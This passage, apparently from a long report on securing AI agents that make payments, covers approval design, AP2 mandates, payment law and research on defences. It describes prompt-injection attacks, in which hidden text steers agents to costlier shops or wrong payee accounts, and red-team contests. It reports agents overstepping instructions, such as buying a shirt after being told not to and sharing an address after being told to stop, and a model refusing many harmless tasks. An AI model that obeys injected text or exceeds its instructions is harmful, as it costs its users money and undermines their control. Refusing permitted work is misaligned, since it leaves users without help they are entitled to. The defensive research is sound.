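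Robb then told Muse to stop giving out his address and asked some friends to test it. Muse gave the address to five more people, according to Politis' *Ένας αγοραστής στην πόρτα*, a Greek-language column that draws on the Guardian's reporting. This is one user's account of one product, but it suggests that people should withdraw a permission in the settings rather than rely on telling the agent to stop.

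### Making approvals worth having

The simplest remedy is to ask for approval less often. Captain Compliance's *NIST's Warning on Agentic AI*, a vendor's summary of NIST's August blog post, recommends reserving human approval for rare, high-impact steps. It compares constant requests to a known attack in which a thief with a stolen password sends login prompts to the victim's phone until the victim approves one to make them stop.

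Suppose the company receives 1,000 invoices a month and Ben has 20 hours for approvals. If he approves every invoice, he has 72 seconds for each. If he approves only the 60 invoices above €5,000, he has 20 minutes for each and can call the supplier if one looks doubtful. Fixed rules, aggregate limits and the AI reviewer then have to cover the other 940.

*Medical error in neonatal units*, a survey of 89 Italian units, seems to support the opposite conclusion. Units that double-checked the preparation of only high-risk drugs had six times the odds of reporting frequent errors, compared with units that double-checked all drugs. But units without any double-check did not report significantly more errors than those that checked everything, which is hard to explain if the checks caused the difference. The units also reported their own errors, and those with more errors may have introduced checks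 for their riskiest drugs in response. The survey is still a reason to monitor the payments Ben no longer sees, for example by having someone review a random sample.

A larger decision may also get more attention than a series of small ones. Anthropic found that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code proposed, compared with 3% of individual requests. Users may reject a plan because they want a different approach, so the gap doesn't prove they were looking for danger. For invoices, Ben could approve a weekly list of payments to familiar suppliers as one decision, with a single digest for the whole list. He should approve large or unusual payments separately, because a forged one is easy to miss among forty good ones.

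The display matters as well. Tsipursky recommends showing the recipient, the exact change, the money at stake and the consequences, along with visible ways to refuse, ask a question or pass the decision to someone else. Ben's screen might read:

> €48,200.00 will leave the main bank account today.
>
> Payee: the supplier, account ending in 4471
>
> Account details: unchanged for three years
>
> Purchase order: €48,200.00; the warehouse confirmed delivery on Monday
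>
> AI reviewer: no objection
>
> Approve / Refuse / Ask a question / Pass to another manager

If the account had changed last week, the line reporting the change should come first. It may be better to hide the AI reviewer's opinion until Ben has formed his own, since seeing "no objection" would make him more likely to agree.

For the largest payments, the company could also ask Ben to type the amount from the invoice before he sees the agent's figure. If the agent has entered €84,200 and Ben types €48,200, the software flags the difference. If Ben only had to confirm €84,200, he might see the number he expected, as the second nurse might when the first reads out the answer. Typing takes longer than clicking, which is another reason to limit the number of requests.

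The company can test whether Ben catches errors by planting some. Tsipursky suggests a simulation in which an agent presents a convincing purchase request and then quietly changes one of its terms. The company can check whether the employee notices and whether the software cancels the original approval. Airports similarly use software that adds images of fake weapons to X-ray scans of luggage.

Planted errors may also make people more alert. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered images. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Wrong invoices are rare too, although checking an invoice is a different task from searching an image.

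The payment system must block every planted payment even if Ben approves it. If he does, it should tell him straight away that he missed a test. Measuring one person's detection rate takes a while. With two planted errors a week, Ben would see 26 in three months. If he caught 20, his true detection rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 89%, which is precise enough to distinguish him from someone who catches 14%.

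An approver also has to be free to refuse. If a refusal brings an angry call from the sales department while a wrong approval goes unnoticed, Ben will learn to approve. The company can protect him by keeping payments on hold until he answers, not judging him on speed, and letting him refuse without proving that something is wrong. He also needs enough knowledge to judge the payment. If he doesn't know what the supplier delivers, he can compare two numbers but can't tell whether the company should pay.

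### The two-person rule in the EU AI Act

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act already requires two human checks for remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it.

The word "separately" rules out a check in which one person announces the answer and the other agrees. Article 14 also requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system can disregard or override its output, and that they stay aware of the tendency to rely on it too much. The two-person rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, so many police uses may fall outside it.

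The rule was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed it to 2 December 2027 through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus. In July 2026, the National Law Review reported that the amending law had entered into force. The rule doesn't cover supplier payments, so a company that wants two people to approve its €48,200 payment has to write that into its own policy.

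## How do payment systems authorise purchases made by agents?

### One amount, one payee

EU law already ties a customer's confirmation to one payment, much as the digest ties Ben's approval to the €48,200. Under the second Payment Services Directive (2015), banks and other payment providers must normally apply *strong customer authentication* when someone pays online, which combines two independent proofs, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. The authentication must cover a specific amount and payee. Detailed rules in force since September 2019 require the provider to show the customer both, and any change to either invalidates the confirmation.

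Suppose Ana buys shoes online for €199. Her bank's app shows the amount and the shop's name, and she confirms with her fingerprint. If the shop then asks for €209, she has to confirm again.

This rule is hard to apply when the buyer is absent. In the morning, Ana asks an agent to buy the shoes from any of three shops once the price falls below €200. In the afternoon, the agent finds them for €187 while Ana is in a meeting. She couldn't have confirmed the amount or the payee in the morning, because nobody knew them yet.

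The rules allow some exceptions, but none fits this purchase well:

- *Exemptions.* A provider may skip strong authentication for some payments, including those of up to €30, repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee, and payments it rates as low-risk. The provider decides whether to use an exemption, so the agent can't count on one.
- *Payments that the merchant initiates.* Ana can authenticate once to set up an arrangement with her electricity company, which then collects a different amount each month. This requires her to know the merchant in advance.
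- *Batches.* Ana can confirm several payments together, but only for a fixed total and named payees.

EU negotiators reached a provisional agreement on replacement legislation in November 2025, so these details may change.

### Google's Agent Payments Protocol

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets an agent prove that it is authorised to make a purchase. Google announced it in September 2025 and released version 0.2 in April 2026. Working groups of the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkeys, are now turning it into a standard.

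AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, uses *mandates*, which are signed digital records of what the buyer has authorised. There are two kinds:

| Mandate | What it fixes | Who verifies it |
|---|---|---|
| Checkout mandate | The merchant, the goods and the price | The merchant |
| Payment mandate | The amount, the payee and the card or other payment method | The credential provider (for example, the buyer's digital wallet), the card network if it takes part, and the merchant's payment processor |

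Each mandate can be *closed*, covering one final purchase, or *open*, setting conditions for a purchase the agent has yet to find. If the buyer is present, the buyer signs the closed mandates. If not, the buyer signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones with its own key. The open mandates name that key, so another agent can't use them.

Buyers sign on a *trusted surface*, a screen that must not rely on a language model. AP2 also has a simpler option, in which the agent's provider signs with its own key to vouch for the buyer's consent. The merchant then has to trust the provider.

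The specification also allows one company to play several or all of the roles. If the same company supplied the agent, the consent screen and the wallet, it would handle the request, the approval and the release of the payment credential, so every signature could be valid without any separation of duties.

### Buying shoes for $199

AP2's documentation uses a $199 pair of trainers as an example. With the buyer present, the purchase follows the steps in AP2's *Flow Examples*, slightly simplified here:

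1. The agent puts the shoes in a basket, and the merchant signs a checkout that lists one pair at $199.
2. The agent drafts both mandates, and the trusted surface shows them to the buyer.
3. The buyer confirms, for instance with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs the mandates. Both contain the same digest of the merchant's checkout, so neither is valid for a different order.
4. The agent sends the payment mandate to the credential provider, which verifies it and returns a payment token for this purchase.
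5. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandate to the merchant, which compares the mandate with its current order.
6. The merchant's payment processor verifies that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the payment. The merchant and the processor each issue a signed receipt.

The card issuer then approves or declines the payment. *Beyond the Mandate* (Aviv, Gandh and colleagues, 2026) points out that AP2 does not change how issuers do this. The issuer may receive a signal that an agent took part and can ask the buyer for further authentication. But an approval doesn't show that the issuer has examined the mandate.

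The closed payment mandate fixes the amount and the payee, as the EU rule requires. But the rule also requires the payment provider to authenticate the customer, so a fingerprint in another company's app helps only if the provider can treat it as part of its own authentication.

### The same shoes under an advance mandate

If the buyer leaves before the agent has found the shoes, the open mandates set the limits. The middle columns of this table follow the example in AP2's *Payment Mandate* and the matching checkout mandate:

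| Limit | Value in the open mandates | The agent's purchase | A purchase that would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | At most $200 | $199 | $199 plus $15 for delivery |
| Merchant | One named shop | That shop | A cheaper shop that isn't named |
| Goods | One pair of a particular model in size 9 | That pair | Two pairs |
| Expiry | One hour after signing | 13 seconds after signing | 70 minutes after signing |

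The merchant checks the limits in the checkout mandate, and the credential provider checks those in the payment mandate. Both must run these checks with ordinary code, even if they use a language model to communicate with the agent. If the purchase falls outside a limit, either can ask the buyer to come back and approve it directly.

An open mandate can also allow repeat purchases, with a maximum number and a total budget. Whoever verifies the budget has to keep a running total of spending.

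AP2 is weaker against duplicate purchases. Suppose the buyer names two shops, and a manipulated agent orders the shoes from both. Each shop receives a valid mandate for $199. The specification forbids this, but AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* only says credential providers, networks and processors "MAY" reject overlapping mandates. The main safeguard is therefore software on the agent's side, which should keep the signing key out of the model's reach. The buyer would be better protected if the credential provider always rejected the second mandate.

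The documentation is also inconsistent about units. It defines the price limit as a whole number of cents, but one of its examples gives a maximum of 100.50. If one program writes 20,000 to mean cents and another reads it as dollars, a $200 cap becomes $20,000.

### Visa, Mastercard, and OpenAI with Stripe

In April 2025, Visa announced Intelligent Commerce and Mastercard announced Agent Pay. Both replace the buyer's card number with a token for an agent to use. In September 2025, OpenAI and the payment company Stripe introduced the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) for purchases inside ChatGPT. Jiang, Yu and colleagues (2026) report in *A Formal Analysis of Agent Payment Protocols* that an ACP payment token is limited by amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry.

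The rows for Visa and Mastercard describe the designs as the companies announced them, and later versions may differ:

| Scheme | Who holds the payment credential | What limits it carries | What proves the buyer's intent |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP2 | The credential provider, which releases a token for a purchase | Those in the mandates, such as price, merchant and expiry | Mandates signed by the buyer, or by the agent's provider on the buyer's behalf |
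| Visa Intelligent Commerce | Visa's token service, which issues a token for the agent to use | Spending conditions set by the buyer | The buyer's authenticated instructions to Visa |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | Mastercard's token service, which issues a token tied to a registered agent | The permissions the buyer gives that agent | The buyer's authenticated consent |
| ACP | A payment provider such as Stripe, which issues a token for the merchant to charge | Amount, currency, merchant, checkout session and expiry | The buyer's confirmation in the agent's app |

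All four keep the full card number away from the language model, a clear improvement on giving an agent a bank password. They differ most in the last column. A merchant using AP2 can keep a signed record and verify it later, while one using ACP as first released depends more on the app's own record of what the buyer confirmed.

Many payment systems for agents have been announced, but there is less evidence of actual use. Aviv and colleagues found no complete public deployment of AP2 to test, so they built their own. Jiang and colleagues cite more than 75 million transactions in 30 days on x402, a protocol that lets programs pay for data and online services. That figure comes from x402 and doesn't show how many of the payments a person authorised individually.

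The schemes haven't settled on a common standard either. EMVCo, which manages the technical standards for chip cards, has published a framework for card payments by agents and asked for comments by 30 September, according to Biometric Update's *Anthropic pushes Claude deeper into agentic commerce as identity standards evolve*. EMVCo describes the framework as a foundation for a possible specification. The Paypers' *Ant International expands AMP, partners with Visa* reports that Visa and Mastercard are also working with the payment company Ant International on a shared way to identify agents, though each network will keep its own checks.

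On 6 October 2026, the software company Sierra announced another open standard with Meta, Shopify, Stripe and Walmart. Stripe and Shopify had already joined a rival protocol run by Visa, according to *Sierra announces Personal Agent Protocol, an open standard for personal AI agents* (Dina, 2026). For now, a merchant that wants to sell to every agent may have to support several protocols.

### What security researchers have found

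Jiang and colleagues used a program called Tamarin to search for flaws in AP2, ACP, x402 and a fourth protocol, MPP. Tamarin explores the sequences of messages a protocol allows, including repeated and simultaneous ones, and either proves that a security property holds in the model or looks for a sequence that breaks it. Of the 86 cases they examined, 46 reproduced known problems or helped calibrate the method, and 40 were new findings.

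Typically, each step is valid on its own but inconsistent with the others. For example, a payment might be genuine but not correspond to the service the merchant delivers. The 40 findings are inconsistencies in models of the protocols, not actual thefts, but the researchers backed up ten representative ones with working code or other practical evidence. For each violation they retained, they also found a small change to the model that repaired it. They reported the problems to the developers, who were still investigating or fixing several of them when the paper appeared.

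Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to the ways companies might deploy AP2. They rated eight of these high in at least one arrangement, and their demonstrations covered all eight. The ratings assume the company has added no safeguards of its own, so they are more useful for deciding what to fix first than for estimating how often attacks will succeed. One risky arrangement is a tool server that the buyer's agent and the merchant's agent both use, because an attacker who controls the server can mislead both sides of the sale.

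*Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports 14 weaknesses in the sample code for AP2 version 0.2 and attributes three of them to the protocol's design. One of the three is that AP2 does not enforce limits on payees. The current specification does require verifiers to enforce such a limit, but only if the mandate contains one. The paper also uses mandate names from the first version, so some of its criticisms of the design may not apply to the current specification. The weaknesses were found in sample code rather than a live payment service, although developers often copy sample code.

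After researchers showed that an attacker could reuse mandates in the first version of AP2, Google added defences against this in version 0.2. According to AP2's documentation, preventing prompt injection isn't feasible. The protocol treats every agent as a potential attacker and relies on the mandates to limit the damage.

### What a valid mandate can't show

A mandate can show that a purchase was within its limits, but not that it was a good choice. Suppose the open mandate names two shops, and the shoes cost $120 at one and $199 at the other. A hidden instruction on a web page leads the agent to the more expensive shop. The signatures are valid and the price is below $200, but the buyer pays $79 more than necessary. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), which tested the first version of AP2, makes the same distinction between what the agent executes, which AP2 controls, and how it decides, which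 AP2 does not.

The cap still limits the buyer's loss on this purchase to $200. A tight cap and a short list of merchants therefore limit the effect of a bad decision even if nobody detects it. A mandate for "office supplies, up to €5,000, any shop" gives much less protection.

The limits may also be wrong. In AP2, the agent drafts the mandates, so they can include its misunderstandings of what the buyer wants. The buyer is supposed to notice these errors on the trusted surface. But people who approve many requests miss a lot, as Anthropic's test with planted commands showed, and a buyer who expects to see shoes may not check the size.

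A mandate also can't show whether an employee had the company's permission to buy, or whether the goods arrived. The company and the merchant need other records for that.

Without a mandate, even accurate records may not settle a dispute. Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not to buy it. The agent buys it anyway, using access that the user granted weeks earlier. The shop has a valid order, the payment service has a valid charge, and the agent's provider has the instruction not to buy, but nothing connects the instruction to the charge. If the shop had required a mandate for this task, it would have had a reason to refuse the order.

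### Payments by companies

These protocols would do little for the €48,200 invoice. They are designed for purchases in which a shop signs a checkout while the agent is buying, but this supplier emailed an invoice after delivering the goods. The company will probably pay by bank transfer, so it still depends on separating three steps: Carla creates the supplier record, Ben approves the payment and the payment system releases it.

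Many companies release payments as a file containing hundreds of transfers. Someone who can edit the file after Ben's approval and before the bank receives it can change an account number without altering the invoice. The payment system should therefore send the file directly to the bank, or the bank should ask a second person to confirm a digest of the final file.

The bank can also check Carla's step independently. Since 9 October 2025, banks in the euro area have had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a customer authorises a euro transfer. If the forger's account ending in 9020 is in another name, the bank will warn the company. Business customers can opt out of this check when they send payments in batches, but a company that lets an agent prepare its payments has good reason not to. A matching name doesn't prove that the account belongs to the right supplier,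 since a forger may have registered a company with a similar name.

EU rules also allow banks to skip strong customer authentication for some business-only payment systems if the national regulator is satisfied that those systems are at least as secure. Ben's approval inside the company then matters even more, because the bank might not require anyone to confirm the amount and payee for each transfer.

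For small online purchases, a company can get much of the benefit of a mandate from a *virtual card*, a card number that the issuer creates for a particular purpose. A card that has a €200 limit, works at only one merchant and expires on Friday restricts the agent no matter what the agent has read. The issuer enforces these limits, so the merchant doesn't need to support a new protocol. But the card doesn't record which goods the company wanted.

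The evidence that finance departments keep the three steps apart is weaker than the amount of advice might suggest. GAO's standards and the audit rules set out what organisations should do, and software manuals describe what a system can enforce, but none of them show how often employees borrow a colleague's login at the end of the month. Court records, such as those on Citibank and Dixon, are more reliable, but they cover single cases and don't show how common such failures are or how companies have changed their controls for AI agents.

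### Who bears the loss?

The law is fairly clear when a thief makes a payment without the customer's consent. In the EU, the payment provider must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A consumer bears at most €50, unless they acted fraudulently or with gross negligence. The provider must prove that it authenticated the payment, and a record of the card or login being used isn't necessarily enough to prove that the customer authorised it.

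The law is also fairly clear when an agent makes a poor choice within its limits. If the buyer authorised the agent to spend up to $200 on shoes at a named shop, the payment is authorised even if the shoes are disappointing. EU consumers can usually return goods bought online within 14 days, whether or not an agent chose them. It is much less certain whether they can also recover a loss from the agent's provider, which depends on the contract and on consumer law.

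The difficult case is an agent that has valid access but exceeds its instructions, as in the shirt example. Under the official commentary on Regulation E, the US rule covering debit cards and bank accounts, a consumer who gives someone access is fully liable if that person goes beyond what they were allowed to do, until the consumer tells the bank that the person may no longer make transfers. A bank could argue that an AI agent is like a co-worker with a borrowed card. The customer could reply that a program isn't a "person" under the regulation, and that a hidden instruction from a stranger caused the payment. The rule predates AI agents, and its text does not settle whether it applies to these payments.

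In the EU, the dispute would probably depend on whether the buyer consented to the payment. If a mandate allows $200 and the credential provider lets through a payment of $230, the buyer has a strong argument that they never authorised it. If the buyer only told the agent in a chat not to buy, and the agent's access technically allowed purchases, the bank has a stronger case than it would have with a mandate.

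Companies get less protection than consumers. EU law lets a bank and a business customer agree to drop some of the consumer rules, including the €50 cap and the bank's burden of proof. In the United States, a bank that follows an agreed and commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith can often treat a payment order as the company's own, even if nobody authorised it. If the agent sends the €48,200 to the account ending in 9020 and Ben approves the payment, the company will probably bear the loss, unless the bank failed in a duty such as the name check. The company will usually still owe the supplier the full amount.

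AP2's mandates and receipts can serve as evidence in a dispute, but the specification leaves it to others to resolve the dispute and decide who pays. US Senator Mark Warner introduced the AI AGENT Act on 21 July 2026. According to Fortune, the bill would generally require certain agents to keep real-time records of their actions and would direct NIST to identify or develop standards for proving that a user had delegated authority. It would not expressly require records that connect the user's instruction to the final payment across different companies.

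Some firms are filling the gap by contract. Ant International, for example, offers merchants a money-back guarantee against risks specific to agents. A company that buys an accounts-payable agent can likewise negotiate who pays if the agent exceeds its limits. The provider will probably ask what the limits were and who could change them, so the company should keep the signed grant and its payment policy with the contract.

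## How much do these controls reduce harm, and what do they cost?

Most evidence on how well these controls work comes from experiments in which researchers try to make an agent do harm and count how often they succeed. None of the experiments described here involved real supplier payments. The closest to a test of separation of duties is a September 2026 study by Jing, an independent researcher, which divided control over an agent's actions on a Windows computer among four roles.

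### Four roles on one computer

A *planner* drafts an action, such as moving a file. A *policy gate*, a program with 17 written rules, allows the action, denies it or refers it to a person. An *executor* with the necessary privileges rechecks the approval and runs the action, and an *auditor* regularly reviews the log. In accounts payable, these four roles roughly correspond to the agent that enters the €48,200 payment, the payment policy, the payment system and Carla's reconciliation.

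Jing assumed that the agent was hostile or that an attacker had taken it over, and wrote 313 test cases:

| Group | Cases | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary work | 54 | Can the agent still do its job? |
| Openly dangerous operations | 74 | Does the system stop plainly harmful actions? |
| Disguised dangerous operations | 122 | Does it still stop them in another form? |
| Changes and reuse after approval | 31 | Does an approval cover only what the approver saw? |
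| Faults, such as a missing policy file | 32 | Does the system fail closed? |

The main measure, *effective attack success*, is the share of 117 disguised operations that the system permitted. It excludes five others that could not have run in any case. Jing also counted an operation as permitted if the gate required approval, assuming that a manipulated agent would approve its own request.

The study compared eight versions of the system, from no controls to all of them. These five show the main steps:

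| Version | Attacks permitted, of 117 | Effective attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Direct execution, with no controls | 115 | 98.3% |
| Simple gate that checks the text of a command | 51 | 43.6% |
| Full architecture with four roles | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, plus a check of the exact file before it runs | 36 | 30.8% |
| The same, plus an operating-system sandbox | 9 | 7.7% |

(One of the other versions, which accepted only structured requests, had a rate of 22.2%. Only 18 of the attacks applied to it, so its rate isn't comparable.)

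The simple gate stopped 64 attacks, more than all the later additions combined. The rest of the architecture stopped another 15, but that step changed several things at once, so the result doesn't show which of them helped. The last step added only the sandbox, which stopped another 27. Without the sandbox, nearly a third of the attacks got through, so dividing the roles was not enough by itself against a hostile agent.

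Checking the exact file made no difference to these attacks because it addresses a different danger, an agent changing something after approval. The check raised the share of such cases that the system blocked from 61.3% (19 of 31) to 90.3% (28 of 31). Comparing digests, which stops the agent from replacing account 4471 with 9020 after Ben's approval, is the same kind of check. In a live test of seven changes made after approval, two deleted a decoy file before Jing added the file check, and none ran afterwards. Making each approval work only once raised the share of reused approvals that the system blocked from 77.8% to 100%.

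The 7.7% figure covers only disguised operations. For openly dangerous ones, the final version had a "false allow" rate of 23.0% (17 of 74 cases). It seems odd that plain attacks would succeed more often than disguised ones. Some of the 17 may be requests that the gate referred to a person. Those would count as allowed here, but might not go ahead in a company where someone independent reviews them.

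### A partly modelled sandbox

The 7.7% is also partly a prediction, because Jing used a model of what the sandbox would stop instead of running every attack in the real one. To test the model, Jing then ran 94 of the attacks in the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five (7.6%) had an effect, although only one was a clear escape from the sandbox.

The close match between 7.6% and 7.7% looks like a coincidence. The model had also predicted that five of the 94 attacks would have an effect, but it picked five different ones.

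A second experiment gives better evidence that the sandbox helps. Jing ran the same attacks with the real sandbox on and off, which produced 88 usable pairs. Switching it off turned 45 refusals into executions, and no attack went the other way. (During the first attempt without the sandbox, two of the test attacks reached the live system and deleted a protected file, which the researcher had to restore. Anyone repeating the experiment should use a separate machine.)

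The results also call for caution because the study is a preprint by a single author, Jing, who wrote both the system and the attacks and tested them on one machine. Jing fixed faults that the benchmark revealed, then reported results on the same cases, so new attacks might succeed more often. The study also leaves out colluding agents, so it doesn't show whether the four roles would stop agents from approving one another's requests.

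### Refused tasks, lost records and hidden faults

The final version refused 6 of the 54 ordinary tasks, or 11.1%. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be between 5% and 22%. The first count was 11 refusals, but five came from an error in the model of the sandbox, which classified file reads as writes.

The gate refused none of the ordinary tasks. The six refusals came from the sandbox, because its list of folders in which the agent could work differed from the gate's. A company could have the same problem if its payment policy allowed a supplier that the bank's settings did not.

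If a check on supplier payments also refused 11.1% of correct payments, and each delay cost €40, the average cost would be €4.44 per correct payment. If the check caught every wrong payment, it would break even when the agent made one €48,200 mistake for about every 10,900 correct payments. For €40 invoices, it would break even only with one mistake for every nine correct payments. An accounts department's refusal rate might be much higher or lower than the rate in a test on Windows files.

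The log recorded every step when the test ran one action at a time, but up to 31% of the records disappeared when several programs wrote to it at once. Jing fixed this by making the programs take turns. No records were lost in the repeated tests, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

The checks also slowed as the log grew. With 50,000 lines, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds. This fell to less than one millisecond after Jing changed the software to search from the newest entry backwards. Finding the oldest entry still took 228 milliseconds, down from 676. A system that makes a few hundred decisions a day would reach 50,000 lines within a month or two, so speed measured on an empty log is a poor guide to later performance.

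Losing log records was one of four faults that the benchmark found and design review had missed. The others were:

- The system compared an approval with the description of a request and ignored the file that would actually run.
- An agent could use the same approval again.
- A programming error made two kinds of request fail every time.

The last of these is the easiest to overlook, because the software recorded each failure as a refusal, so a broken part made the system look stricter. Similarly, if a typing error caused a payment system to reject every invoice from one subsidiary, the rejections would make the system look very secure in a report on blocked payments. To find such faults, a company has to try complete transactions, including legitimate ones, in a test copy of the system.

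The system didn't always fail closed either. It did so in 87.5% of the cases in which Jing had deliberately broken something.

### Telling the model to ask first

A company could avoid most of this work if instructing an agent to "get approval before doing anything dangerous" were enough. Jing gave such an instruction to Claude Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Each model judged 150 cases five times, for 2,250 attempts in total.

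The models permitted 78.1% of the dangerous operations (349 of 447 usable answers) and 94.7% of the disguised ones. These figures also count a request for confirmation as permission, even though a model that asked was following its instruction to seek approval. By this measure GPT-6 Astra permitted every dangerous operation, but about a third of its answers across all its cases were requests for confirmation. If Ben had answered those requests, fewer operations would have gone ahead. The 78.1% is a fair estimate only where the agent itself, or someone who approves everything, answers such requests.

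The low agreement between attempts is a problem however one counts. It ranged from 48.7% to 71.3% depending on the model, even though Jing had set temperature, the setting that controls how much a model's answers vary, to zero.

Counting the majority answer for each case gives these results:

| System | Ordinary tasks not carried out | Disguised attacks permitted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, instructions only | 1 of 30 (3.3%) | 53 of 59 (89.8%) |
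| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, instructions only | 0 of 30 | 56 of 59 (94.9%) |
| GPT-6 Astra, instructions only | 0 of 30 | 59 of 59 (100%) |
| Four roles with the sandbox | 6 of 54 (11.1%) | 9 of 117 (7.7%) |

The last row isn't directly comparable with the others. The models judged a sample of 150 cases, which may have been easier or harder than the full set of 313 that the four-role system handled. Each model's result combines five answers per case, while the system's comes from one decision. Unusable answers also count as tasks not carried out, which accounts for most of the one failure by Claude Opus 5. For these reasons, Jing doesn't test whether the differences are statistically significant. Sampling alone is unlikely to explain a gap as wide as 89.8% against 7.7%, but the exact size of the gap means little.

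The middle column also understates the extra work the instructions create. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash carried out every ordinary task by this count, but it asked for confirmation in 62.7% of its answers on those tasks, and a manager would have to deal with all those requests.

Using a language model for such decisions is also expensive, whereas the policy gate has no model fees. The three models cost an average of $0.22 per decision, or $220 for 1,000 invoices at one decision each. The most expensive model cost roughly 400 times as much as the cheapest.

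### Progent

Rules written in advance may not suit an agent whose tasks change. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) lets a language model write a separate policy for each task. The model reads the user's request and lists the permitted tool calls, and ordinary software blocks all other calls. If the model later proposes a change, a program called a solver checks whether the new policy would permit anything the old one didn't. Narrower policies take effect automatically, but wider ones need approval.

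Suppose the policy for the supplier's invoice allows payment only to account 4471. If small print leads the model to add account 9020, the solver detects that the new policy is wider, and the change does not take effect until it is approved.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, messaging, travel and office tasks in which attackers plant instructions in the material an agent reads. With GPT-4o as the agent, Progent cut the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0%. On Agent Security Bench, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Agents completed about as many tasks as they did without Progent.

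These results assume a careless user who approves every policy expansion. With a person reviewing the first policy and every proposed expansion, attack success on AgentDojo fell to 0%. This is a best case because it assumes a reviewer with strong security awareness. By comparison, most of Anthropic's testers missed a clearly dangerous command. However, Progent requires human approval much less often, for only 6% of policy changes.

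Progent can't stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs. Shi and colleagues therefore left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade an agent to choose a different but legitimate hotel. The same limit applies when an agent with permission to buy shoes picks a pair at $199 over the same pair at $120.

The Progent researchers' own tests didn't include any 2026 models, but *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on five models, including GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek V4 Flash. It also used a more realistic attacker, a program that rewrites its planted text using feedback on whether the last version worked. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, the attacks succeeded in 52.4% of cases without a defence and 7.7% with Progent. Progent lowered the completion rate for ordinary tasks by at most 7 percentage points.

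PIGuard, a filter that tries to recognise planted instructions in what an agent reads, was less effective when the attacker rewrote the attacks. With the same agent, it stopped all of the benchmark's fixed attacks, but 28.0% of the rewritten ones succeeded.

### CaMeL

CaMeL (Debenedetti et al., 2025) keeps untrusted text away from the model that plans the task. That model receives only the user's request and writes a short program for the whole task. A second model reads documents such as invoices but can't use any tools. The software that runs the program tracks where each piece of data came from.

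Small print on an invoice therefore can't add a payment to the program. It could still supply a false account number for a payment already in the program, so CaMeL also lets a company set rules for what data may go into each tool call. Condition 3, which requires the account to be in the supplier directory, could be one of these rules.

In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL on five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. They ran 949 attacks on each model in an adapted version of AgentDojo where one agent gives work to several others. CaMeL reduced the average attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, even though they set no rules for the data.

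Most of that improvement came from older models such as GPT-4.1, where the share of attacks that succeeded fell from 36.1% to 0.5%. CaMeL could add little to newer models, because without it GPT-5.5 resisted every attack and Claude Fable 5 resisted all but 1.5%. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution against concluding that GPT-5.5 is immune, since attacks succeeded against every leading model tested in a large public competition.

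CaMeL reduces task completion much more than Progent does. On 112 industrial maintenance tasks from the AssetOpsBench benchmark, it lowered the share completed by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Most failures occurred because the first model had to write its program before the agent had read the documents. If the purchase order for an invoice turns out to be missing, an ordinary agent can then search the mailbox, but an agent using CaMeL can do so only if its program already includes that step.

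Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 harmless tasks in the adapted AgentDojo, even though none contained a planted attack. Peters-Gill and colleagues suspect that the model associated the test environment with attacks. A benchmark can therefore make a model look less useful than it would be in actual use.

The protection also doesn't automatically carry over between agents. Text that the first agent handled as data can reach the next as part of its instructions, and every attack that still succeeded against CaMeL worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a version that sends instructions and data separately. It stopped all the attacks, but its average task completion rate was 3.2 percentage points lower than ordinary CaMeL's. A company whose accounts-payable agent uses sub-agents would need a similar separation.

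*SecureClaw* (2026), a paper on a rival system, offers a direct comparison of CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo cases:

| System | Attacks that succeeded, of 629 | Ordinary tasks completed, of 97 |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | 24 (3.8%) | 59 (60.8%) |
| CaMeL | 0 | 29 (29.9%) |

The comparison is not neutral and required adapting both programs to the test, but Ma and colleagues found a similar trade-off. CaMeL was the most effective of their ten defences and reduced the number of completed tasks the most on four of the five models.

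### A signed passport

*Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes a system that gives each agent a signed "passport" listing what it may do and within what limits. Before every tool call, software outside the model checks the request against the passport and a set of written rules, then allows or denies the call and signs a record of the decision. If the software can't complete the check, it denies the call.

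In a public contest with a $5,000 prize, people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorised transfers. At the easiest level, where the passport permitted almost any transfer, 588 of 788 attempts succeeded (74.6%). In most of the other 200, the model declined to request the transfer. At the hardest level, none of 879 attempts succeeded.

The 0% is less impressive than it looks because the passport at the hardest level granted no capabilities and had a limit of $0, so it would have blocked legitimate transfers too. Elsewhere the paper describes this level as allowing transfers to listed recipients within a limit, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of $0. The result does show that persuading the model isn't enough, since participants in several sessions convinced it to request a transfer and the software still blocked it.

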